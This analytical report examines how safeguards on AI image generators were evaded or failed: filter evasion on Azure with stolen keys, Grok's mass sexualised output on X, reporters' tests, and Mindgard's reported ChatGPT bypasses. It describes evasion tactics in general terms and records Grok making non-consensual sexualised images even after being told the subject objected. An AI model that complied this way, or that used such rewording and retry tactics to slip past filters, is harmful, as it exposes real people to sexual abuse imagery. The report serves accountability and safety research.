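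Microsoft's May 2025 account describes the evasion in general terms. Users altered harmful wording that the filters blocked, and some described celebrities indirectly when their names were blocked. They revised blocked prompts and tried again, shared what worked, and entered thousands of malicious prompts in all. Michael McDonald, a data analyst at the company, said the prompts made it very clear that the users intended to get around the safeguards.

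The repeated attempts also suggest that the filters were blocking a fair number of requests, since people have no reason to keep rewording prompts that work. But the filters still let through thousands of harmful images. If some were sexually explicit, as Microsoft says, the output filter missed them, however users worded their prompts. It is hard to tell how serious that failure was because Microsoft's rules forbid sexually suggestive images as well as explicit ones, and the company has not said how many were of each kind.

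In January 2025 Masada wrote that Microsoft had revoked the group's access, put countermeasures in place and added safeguards aimed at the activity it had seen. By May, Microsoft said that it had addressed the evasion methods and helped the affected customers improve their security. It understandably gave no details, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the fixes, as 404 Media's reporters did with Designer. Microsoft's claims call for some caution because it had tightened Designer's text filter against similar methods only six months before people used them on Azure. Either the company had not applied what it learned from Designer to Azure, or the new users had found variations that the earlier fixes did not cover.

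### Tracing the images through their metadata

Azure attaches provenance metadata called Content Credentials to the images it generates, following the C2PA industry standard, which OpenAI also uses. Microsoft says this metadata helped investigators establish where many of the images they found came from. In the Taylor Swift case, by contrast, nobody has published proof of which tool made the pictures.

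The records survived partly because the group's relay, according to Microsoft, saved a copy of each image to a rented computer in Virginia with the original metadata intact. The system could also replace the metadata with the group's own. Images altered this way could no longer be tied to Azure by their metadata, which may be why Microsoft claims success for "many" images and not all of them.

Provenance metadata confirmed that Azure had made the images, so Microsoft knew it had to fix the problem itself. As Microsoft describes it, the metadata does not identify the person who requested an image. Investigators would presumably have had to match an image against the company's logs to find the stolen key used to make it, and the key would identify only the customer it was stolen from. Microsoft says the group's quarrels and anonymous tips helped it name defendants.

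The metadata also gave Microsoft a legal argument because it contains the company's trademark. Microsoft claims that harmful images carrying its name could make people think it was connected with the images or approved of them. This claim is slightly awkward because the metadata accurately recorded that Microsoft's service made the images. If courts accepted the argument, providers would have one more reason to label their output, but this case doesn't seem to have produced a ruling on it.

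### One party's account

Microsoft normally keeps all prompts and images for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and it knows which customer's key came with each request, so its account of the method is more reliable than an inference from forum posts. It could also investigate the relay's computer and the seized website. The relay kept its own log of prompts and filter results.

In late July 2024, the logs would normally have gone back only to late June, and Microsoft stores no prompts for customers it allows to switch off abuse monitoring. This may be why the company alleges that the scheme began "sometime prior to July 2024" and gives no more exact date.

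No court appears to have tested Microsoft's allegations, and the company had an interest in describing its opponents as sophisticated because that makes its filters look better. It also left the prompts, the images and the celebrities' names out of its filings. That was right for the victims, but it means outsiders can't judge how explicit the images were or how much skill it took to get them. CyberScoop noted that the company had not specified how the images broke its rules.

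Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists claims over computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks, racketeering, and interference with Microsoft's property and contracts. Most of these concern unauthorised access, and Microsoft could win on them without showing that any picture depicted a real person who had not consented. The injured parties in the suit are Microsoft and its customers, not the women in the images. In later lawsuits against xAI, the provider is the defendant.

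Microsoft asks for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of two copyright claims. But "circumvention" in this legal sense includes getting into the service with a stolen key, so 2,500 is not a count of successful filter evasions. The "thousands" of harmful images are also reported without a success rate. Microsoft could have worked out what share of the group's requests its filters stopped, at least for the period its logs covered, but it has not published the figure.

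Microsoft's accounts differ on some details. In a May 2025 article, Microsoft wrote that the complaint accused six toolmakers, and another ten people of making images that broke its terms. The amended complaint lists seven users and clears three of them of making such images. A later filing may have changed the count, or the article may be wrong. The proposed version of the complaint also says that the defendants' communications in furtherance of the scheme continued until at least "January 2025 DATE", an unfilled drafting placeholder. These problems don't undermine the central story, but they are a reason to be cautious about the finer details.

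Press coverage adds little independent support. The Record's report and Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* mostly relay Microsoft's blog post. CyberScoop quoted a message that casts doubt on whether there was a single network, but that message also came from a screenshot Microsoft had released.

### Credential theft since 2024

The amended complaint says the defendants remain a threat and would probably return if they obtained more keys. It also alleges that their activity extended beyond Azure, and that one of them had adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials.

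Stolen access to AI services has since become a wider trade. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for credentials to large language models, and fraudulent bills that have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in some cases charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Searching for exposed credentials has also become easier to automate. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for secrets that let an application act inside a company's systems. These secrets differ from the Azure keys, but people expose them in much the same way.

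These later reports are about fraud and intrusion, and they don't show that anyone is still using stolen keys to make sexual images. There may be less demand for that now, since by the winter of 2025–26 people could use their own X accounts to ask Grok for sexualised pictures of real women.

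## Counting the public output: Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

A user on X could tag the chatbot's account, @Grok, under somebody's photograph, and the account would post the edited picture as a public reply. Outsiders could therefore collect the images in bulk and count them.

People could use Grok by tagging the @Grok account on X, through a chatbot inside X, or through a separate app and website, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Images made with the chatbot or on the separate app and website stay private unless the user shares them. xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made on the app and website. The estimates below cover only what the @Grok account posted, so they leave out an unknown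 number of private images.

### Warnings in 2025

xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. By early May, people were using it to undress women, as Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported for 404 Media. Newcombe, writing for Gizmodo, credited the discovery to a researcher at Bellingcat and described where Grok's limit lay. The chatbot rejected requests for full nudity, but it gave users pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Dozens of users seemed to be doing this, and the practice may have caught on first in Kenya.

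Grok began to refuse such requests after 404 Media's report, according to Digital Camera World. Similar requests succeeded on a very large scale eight months later, so either the fix was narrow or a later change undid it. In between, in July, xAI replaced the image model with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited photograph, which also makes a fake picture of the person more convincing.

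TechSpot dates Grok Imagine's "spicy" mode to August 2025. Users do not seem to have needed this mode to get bikini edits from the @Grok account, which was already making them in May. But the mode showed that xAI treated sexual content as a selling point. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) quotes an expert who said he had warned that the chatbot was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised".

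On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. It did not make the @Grok account post anything, and the account had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The numbers are therefore a poor fit for the claim in *When Grok Becomes A Liability* that the button was the technical trigger for what followed.

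Conger and colleagues found that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, although the button was available for only about a week of that time. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, roughly 14 times as many. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Output then rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to a chart caption in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Musk's post explains the timing better than the button does, though the trend had already started, and press coverage in the first days of January may have drawn in more users. The button could still have helped by showing people that they could edit a stranger's picture.

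### Four counts of the same account

Most of the evidence on scale comes from four counts. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published the first, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg reported a count by Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's article in full. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, and Conger and colleagues at The New York Times each published an estimate on 22 January.

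| Count | Period | Images labelled | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of the sample |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Not reported | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random | Photorealistic people in sexual situations or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% of the sample, or about 3 million |
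| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January without filtering by content. About 8,500 users had requested them. A small version of Google's Gemini classified each image by whether it showed a person and, if so, by the person's apparent gender, age and state of dress. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A check of that size can confirm a share of 53% only to within about ten percentage points, so it rules out large labelling errors but not moderate ones. According to the report, the collection was incomplete and the findings apply only to the images in it.

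CCDH drew its sample at random from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days studied, which makes it a better basis for estimating the total. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image also included images depicting sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images*. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the labelling as AI-assisted classification plus manual review, and a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". If staff looked only at the images the software had flagged, rather than all 20,000, nobody would have caught the ones it missed.

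CCDH is not a neutral party. It campaigns on this subject, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, which was on appeal in January. But CCDH's total is not far from what the newspaper's figures suggest.

Conger and colleagues got the number of posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects data from X. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether the images were sexual, and then people reviewed a selection. They link to OpenAI's moderation guide, which suggests that the second model was the free filter OpenAI offers other companies. They describe their result as conservative.

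Oh's count is the hardest to assess because Bloomberg did not describe how Oh labelled the images. It also gives the most striking comparison, with the other top five websites for such content averaging 79 new undressing images an hour on the same day. That comparison is loose because Grok's figure includes images that were merely suggestive, while the other sites' figure covers undressing.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

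The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's raw counts, so the arithmetic can be checked. Of the 20,000 images sampled, 12,995, or just under 65%, met the definition of sexualised. The account had posted about 4.62 million images, so each sampled image represents about 231. Multiplying 12,995 by 231 gives roughly 3 million. CCDH's own figure is 3,002,712, which looks far more precise than an estimate from a sample could be.

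A different random sample would have given a slightly different share. The standard error measures this variation. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a share within two standard errors of the true one, so the margin of error is roughly 0.7 points either way, or about 31,000 of the 4.62 million images. If the labels were right, the total was therefore very likely between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

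Labelling fewer than one image in 200 can give such a narrow range because the margin of error depends on how many images the researchers label and hardly at all on the total number, provided they choose the images at random.

The estimate for minors is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images. The margin of error is about 20 images either way, or a fifth, so CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show minors has a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

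These margins cover only sampling error, and the labels could be wrong too. If CCDH's method overstated the share of sexualised images by five percentage points, the total would be too high by about 230,000, over seven times the margin of error. Labelling errors matter even more for the estimate of minors, because nobody can reliably tell a person's age from a picture. CCDH was therefore right to write that the images "appear to depict" children. If 20 of the 101 images actually showed young adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600. Reviewers could also have mistaken children for adults, which would make the estimate too low.

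An error in the number of posts would also carry through to the result. CCDH's figure of 4.6 million for 11 days fits well with the newspaper's 4.4 million for nine of those days. Engadget's reporter was also told that analytics companies generally have reliable data on X because they get it through X's API.

With 525,000 labelled images, the same formula gives the newspaper's estimate a sampling error of under 0.2 points. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the two models labelled the images correctly and whether those seven days were typical of the nine.

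### Why the totals differ

CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the newspaper's, mainly because it included more kinds of pictures. CCDH included pictures of men and children. It also included any photorealistic person in swimwear, whereas the newspaper included an image only if its second model classified it as sexual. CCDH's period was also two days longer, but the account posted relatively little on those days.

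Bouchaud's figures help reconcile the two. Of the images with people in minimal attire, 81% showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the whole sample. This is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the two teams used different software and their periods barely overlapped. That agreement is perhaps the best reason to believe that around two in five of the images Grok posted were sexualised pictures of women. The higher figures come from broader definitions.

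Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is lower than the newspaper's, which works out at about 8,300, and CCDH's, at about 11,400. Yet Oh also found the highest share of sexualised images, 85%. If both of Oh's numbers describe the same set of images, the account was posting only about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the newspaper's data imply an average of over 20,000. Oh probably captured only part of the output. In that case 6,700 an hour is too low for the whole account, and 85% may be too high if the images Oh captured were sexualised more often than the rest.

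The estimates for minors also differ. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This group includes images that weren't sexualised, as well as 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud examined the group by hand and found 30 images of young people in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was 0.5%, more than three times as high. The gap could be due to CCDH's wider definition, the later period it covered, or different judgements of age.

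None of the four counts measured consent. CCDH did not examine the requests, so its 3 million includes pictures of imaginary people generated from text alone, and presumably some that people requested of themselves. The data therefore do not establish the "millions" of non-consensual images in the title of the OECD's entry on the case. Most of the images probably showed real people who had not agreed, since Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning @Grok came from someone other than the original poster. But that figure covers every kind of question to Grok, and nobody has published a count of the non-consensual images alone.

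X told the Privacy Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. This figure cannot be compared directly with the worldwide estimates because it covers one country and only posts that somebody reported and X agreed to remove. Still, outsiders who depended on the company's own numbers would have seen little of the problem. The Commissioner took no position on the exact volume, but noted that the companies had not denied that such images were there.

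### xAI's measures, from the first statements to 14 January

The companies told the Commissioner that they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. The @Grok account apologised the same day for a sexualised image of two minors. On 2 January the account posted the message about "lapses in safeguards", and *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* reports that xAI said it was working to improve its systems. Posts from the account are weak evidence of what the company knew or intended, because a chatbot writes them. When women complained to Grok under the pictures, it often apologised and promised to remove them, but many stayed up.

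X's safety team issued its first official statement on Saturday 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the statement neither apologized for what Grok could do nor announced any changes to it. X said that it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, pointed out that the statement focused on child sexual abuse material, although nonconsensual synthetic intimate images of adults are also illegal in many countries. Indicator counted at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features that Musk wrote or reshared on 7 and 8 January.

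X introduced the first technical limit on 9 January (8 January in the newspaper's account), when it allowed only paying users to send image requests to the @Grok account. According to Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026), X said the limit would help hold abusers accountable. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse, lends some support to this reasoning. It argues that paying users are easier to trace and find it harder to return under a new name after a ban. CIR also noted the outrage at a measure that seemed to turn abuse into a paid feature.

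The limit considerably reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. However, Futurism (2026) reported that paying users could still undress people in images, and that Grok's website remained free. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) adds that people without a subscription could still edit images. CIR found that the website required no login or proof of age at the time.

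AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January the share of the account's images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. Restricting a feature to paying users should reduce how many pictures people make, but it has no obvious effect on the share that are sexualised, unless paying users want different things. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards. If so, xAI had probably already tightened its filters when it announced the next change late on 14 January. The trend may also have been fading by then.

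The block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing followed on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that it applied to all users on X, including paying users. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a second measure, geoblocking, which disables a feature based on the user's location. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked alterations of real people's pictures worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where the law prohibits them.

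The larger gap was in Grok's separate app and website. Conger and colleagues reported that the new restrictions did not apply there, so users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics, which had investigated this alongside WIRED, found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than the Grok account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The edit button that X had added in December led straight to the website.

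xAI had therefore put its strictest limits where outsiders could see the output. That was not pointless, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph, in front of her followers, does a kind of harm that a private file does not. But it means that the fall to under 10% says nothing about Grok as a whole, and the methods that had measured the outbreak could not detect whether users simply moved to the website. Reporters later tested both.

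### How much of it was circumvention?

xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented their safeguards, using harmless-sounding words to get explicit images of identifiable people. Some users certainly did. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes people on Reddit sharing prompts that produced explicit pictures, and discussing how to alter them once Grok began to refuse. On 9 January CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material, and a third method that kept explicit images of adults from being deleted. CIR reported them to X.

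Most of the pictures in the counts probably did not require any workaround. Grok on X still usually refused nudity and allowed revealing clothes, as Newcombe had described in May. About half of Bouchaud's sample showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, which users could get by asking.

The most common words in the image requests that Bouchaud collected were plain terms for clothing and for removing it. CIR analysed 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January and found dozens of near-identical ones, which users seemed to have copied from each other. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone. Sexualised requests made up 98% of those about women and 66% of those about men.

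CIR had to search for requests by keyword, a method that misses disguised ones. Its numbers would therefore make circumvention look rare even if it were common. Bouchaud's collection did not have this problem, because it included posts that mentioned @Grok regardless of what else they said.

*When Grok Becomes A Liability* cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts within ten minutes, in which Grok complied fully about 21 times and partly seven times, or a little over a quarter in total. It is unclear whether Grok refused the others, failed to answer them or had not reached them yet. If a filter did stop many of them, it applied its rule inconsistently, because the requests were very similar. A user whose request failed could also try again at no cost.

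Another weakness in the companies' explanation is that harmless-sounding prompts should not have helped a picture past an output filter. A small, cheap Gemini model picked out people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. If Conger and colleagues did use OpenAI's free moderation filter, then a tool that any company can install flagged a very large number of these images as sexual. xAI could have run a similar check before the account posted anything. The check would also have blocked some innocent beach photographs, but xAI could have chosen to accept that, and on 14 January it accepted a similar trade-off.

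The evidence suggests that plain requests produced most of the sexualised images on X, probably a large majority. Circumvention likely explains a smaller number, concentrated among the most explicit images and those of minors, where Grok did have limits to get around. Nobody outside xAI can calculate either share, because none of the four counts matched images to the requests behind them or separated nudity from swimwear. xAI has the requests, and its claim about adversarial users would be more convincing if it had said how many there were.

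On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" made by Grok, and that the number was "literally zero". The CCDH and AI Forensics findings do not strictly contradict this, because they counted sexualised images and images of people in minimal attire. But an image can break the law or xAI's own rules without showing nudity, so Musk's denial covered only part of what people were asking about.

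The companies' main defence to the Commissioner was that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes. Musk had similarly written in early January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Commissioner rejected the companies' argument, partly because they had built and hosted the tool. Uploading is also different because an ordinary user who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas here xAI's model made the picture and xAI's account published it. It is still reasonable to punish people who deliberately make such pictures, and CIR found that some prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse.

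Punishment also comes too late to stop a picture from spreading, and it would have had to reach many people, since Bouchaud's 20,000 images alone came from 8,500 users. X's moderation also didn't work well enough to make the threat of punishment credible. As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. According to Engadget, even when X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct address. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken with her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the pictures to X and got no response, and the pictures were still up when Bloomberg published its article a week later.

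## Tests by reporters and security researchers after announced fixes

Late on 14 January 2026, X announced that Grok's account would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters began testing Grok the same day, and other journalists and a security company tested Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini later in the year. Most of the testers still got pictures that the providers said they had blocked. A single picture is enough to show that a block can fail, so the details of each test matter more than whether it succeeded.

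### Reuters' test of Grok

*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published by Reuters on 3 February, reports the only one of these tests with a published count of both attempts and successes. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. Because the photographs showed only the reporters, nobody outside the group could become a victim of the test.

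In invented scenarios, the reporters told Grok that the photographs showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. Sometimes they added that the person was shy, self-conscious about their body or a victim of abuse.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives figures from Reuters' tests. From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person, with some prompts including both warnings. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

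One reporter in London uploaded a photograph of a male colleague and asked Grok for a picture of him, describing him as shy and saying it was for an office joke. Grok produced the picture. It kept producing more after the reporter said that the colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent, and later that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

The reporters disguised nothing, so this was not circumvention. They even told Grok that the person had not agreed, which a photograph alone cannot show, and Grok still complied. The warnings clearly did not stop Grok reliably, but they may have had some effect. Reuters did not report how many of the unsuccessful prompts contained a warning, so Grok may have refused somewhat more often when it received one.

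Across both rounds, 24 prompts failed to produce the requested image. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or made pictures of different people who seemed to be artificial. Substituting an artificial person could be a deliberate safeguard, and a fairly good one, or a failed edit. If the seven messages were the only real refusals, Grok refused about 7% of the 98 requests.

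The test also supports the earlier evidence that the January fix did not apply to much of Grok. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them.

X had also promised further restrictions where such images are illegal, but did not name the places. A British lawyer told Reuters that people who create non-consensual sexualised images in Britain can face prosecution, yet the reporter in London obtained such images. The restrictions may not have covered Britain or this kind of image, or they may not have worked. xAI may not have finished introducing them when the first round of tests began, soon after the announcement, but that cannot explain the results two weeks later.

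Grok may also have protected women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new measures stopped some of the more obvious requests but users could still get around them. Six of the nine Reuters testers were men, and Reuters did not publish separate results for men and women. If the new filters worked mainly for women, the overall success rate would overstate the risk to women. Still, Grok granted at least one request to put a woman in a bikini after the reporter said the woman had not given permission.

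Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused to produce any images and usually returned a warning about non-consensual content. A few weeks earlier, WIRED had found that Gemini and ChatGPT would turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Google and OpenAI may have tightened their limits between the two tests, but the prompts were also different. Reuters' reporters stated in their prompts that the person had not consented, which is an obvious reason for a chat model to refuse. Someone who wanted such a picture would probably leave that out, so these refusals don't show how the three systems would have responded to a request that didn't mention consent.

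Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its tools. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply. X and xAI did not address detailed questions about the images, and xAI repeatedly sent the stock response "Legacy Media Lies."

### Did Grok improve between the two rounds?

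Grok's success rate for these requests fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second. Reuters had first asked for comment five days before the second round, so xAI had time to make a change in response. The companies did not say whether they had made one, and Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a new model, a new policy or chance.

Reuters used too few prompts to show whether the rate really fell. For two separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between the rates is the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂. Here that is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 55 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 43), or about 9 percentage points. The observed fall was 14 points. A range of two standard errors either side runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 32, so the results are compatible with no change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of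 this size, Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round.

The true uncertainty is even larger, because the formula is meant for independent prompts, and some of the reporters' prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation. Grok may have been more likely to fulfill a request after fulfilling the one before it.

None of this weakens the main finding that Grok was still making these pictures two weeks after xAI's announcement, for people who said outright that the subject objected. That holds whether the true rate in late January was 55% or 80%.

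### Celebrity images in April and June

In April 2026 NBC News found that X users had publicly posted dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people over the previous month. The finding is quoted in a press statement by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group (NCOSE, 2026). Many of the women were pop stars or actors, and Grok had put them in more revealing clothes, such as towels, sports bras and skintight costumes.

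Most of these outfits are not swimwear or underwear, the obvious targets of the January block. Users may have learned to ask for clothes just outside it, or the filter may have failed to detect that the clothes were revealing. IBTimes UK quotes X's safety team as saying that X prohibits "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and using its tools "to undress real people". A picture of a singer in a tight costume arguably fits neither description. The January announcement had covered revealing clothing more generally, so the reply left it unclear whether X thought these pictures broke its rules. In the quoted reply, the team does not mention removing any of them.

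NBC's "dozens" refers only to the images its reporters found, so it cannot be compared with the January estimates for the whole account. It is consistent with a large fall in public output, since anyone searching X in the first week of January could presumably have found dozens within minutes.

In a second investigation, in June, WIRED reporters went through hundreds of public links to Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, mostly celebrities but also a member of the US Congress. Some were obviously artificial, while others were photorealistic. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X took down the corresponding links for breaking its rules.

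That clean-up is weak evidence of better safeguards, because the companies removed pictures that reporters had already found. WIRED could see only what users had chosen to share, and Grok.com does not show when a picture was made. Some of the links had appeared on X just days earlier, but the pictures themselves could have been older. WIRED's finding shows that Grok.com was still hosting such images in June, but it is weaker evidence that Grok would still make them.

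Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought that the filters added since January had reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, was more critical, saying that Grok still fell short of the other mainstream tools. Both views can be right, because a block on editing uploaded photographs helps some people more than others. It helps private individuals most, since an image model is unlikely to be able to produce their faces without a photograph. It may do much less for a celebrity whose face the model can produce from a written description.

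xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had made technical changes to stop users from altering people's clothing in photographs, and that it was checking more actively for forbidden content. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that these safeguards were effective.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, reported two flaws in ChatGPT to OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes how users could get around the safeguards to make sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard says it found this flaw on 1 January. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February.

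OpenAI therefore had 22 days' private notice, whereas software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw. Mindgard had taken nearly four weeks to report the problem. OpenAI later said that it had addressed it.

In May, Mindgard alerted OpenAI to a second flaw. An innocent-looking prompt led ChatGPT to make graphic violent and sexualised images that the user had not asked for. The researchers said they received only an automated reply. They believed OpenAI had then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block.

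The BBC contacted OpenAI and published its report in June. OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said that further small changes to the prompt still produced worrying material.

The images from this second flaw showed invented adults, so they did not count as non-consensual intimate imagery. But Mindgard also told the BBC that, despite OpenAI's fix for the first flaw, it had found another way to make nude deepfakes of real people, and it demonstrated this with a newly generated image. This was nearly five months after Mindgard's first report.

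These findings are more credible than a security company's word alone because the BBC saw how the researchers had instructed the model and reviewed a number of the images. OpenAI did not dispute in its statement that ChatGPT had made them, and it would have had little reason to add safeguards against a method that did not work.

OpenAI described its defences to the BBC in general terms, saying that it combines automated systems with human review and tries to prevent users from uploading material that breaks its policies. It said it was still monitoring the problem and adding protections.

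OpenAI said its June fix targeted a type of prompt, which may help explain why variants of the prompt still worked. If the fix relied mainly on recognising the prompt, a reworded version might get past it, much as altered names had once got past Microsoft Designer. The images must also have passed OpenAI's check on finished pictures, and OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had changed that check.

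Strengthening the output filter is harder for some of this material than for the rest, because OpenAI's guidance allows erotica and extreme gore in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other appropriate contexts. A picture of a wound might therefore be acceptable in a medical conversation but forbidden in another, and a filter that checks only the picture cannot distinguish the two cases. This difficulty is a poor excuse for letting through nude deepfakes of real people, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

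The sequence of events suggests that OpenAI paid more attention to the BBC's questions than to Mindgard's report, as happened with Shane Jones's warning about DALL·E 3. But if Mindgard was right about the earlier attempt to block the prompt, OpenAI had already acted before the BBC got in touch. It may also have been working on a better fix without telling the researchers.

A remaining gap in the safeguards does not prove negligence. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that the developers' task was "mountainous" and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found ways to override the safeguards of every AI system it tested, so it would have been surprising if Mindgard had found nothing. The stronger criticism is that a detailed warning about a specific flaw apparently got an automated reply.

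### The same prompt, refused and granted

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the technique it had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Its researchers said that Grok would make images of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. They shared a video showing the prompt still working the previous weekend. But when Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually produce a forbidden image. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

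The two results are compatible because image services behave partly at random. A chat model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Image models typically start from random noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures, and a filter will rate some as more explicit than others. If a picture's score is close to the filter's cut-off, small differences between pictures can decide whether the user sees it.

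If a hypothetical prompt works on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 92% for 50. A reporter who tried five times would probably see only refusals, while a researcher who tried many more times would almost certainly get an image, so their reports on the same service could differ even if both were accurate.

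A short run of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a fix works. Ten refusals in a row would rule out only bypass success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Axios did not say how many times it tried.

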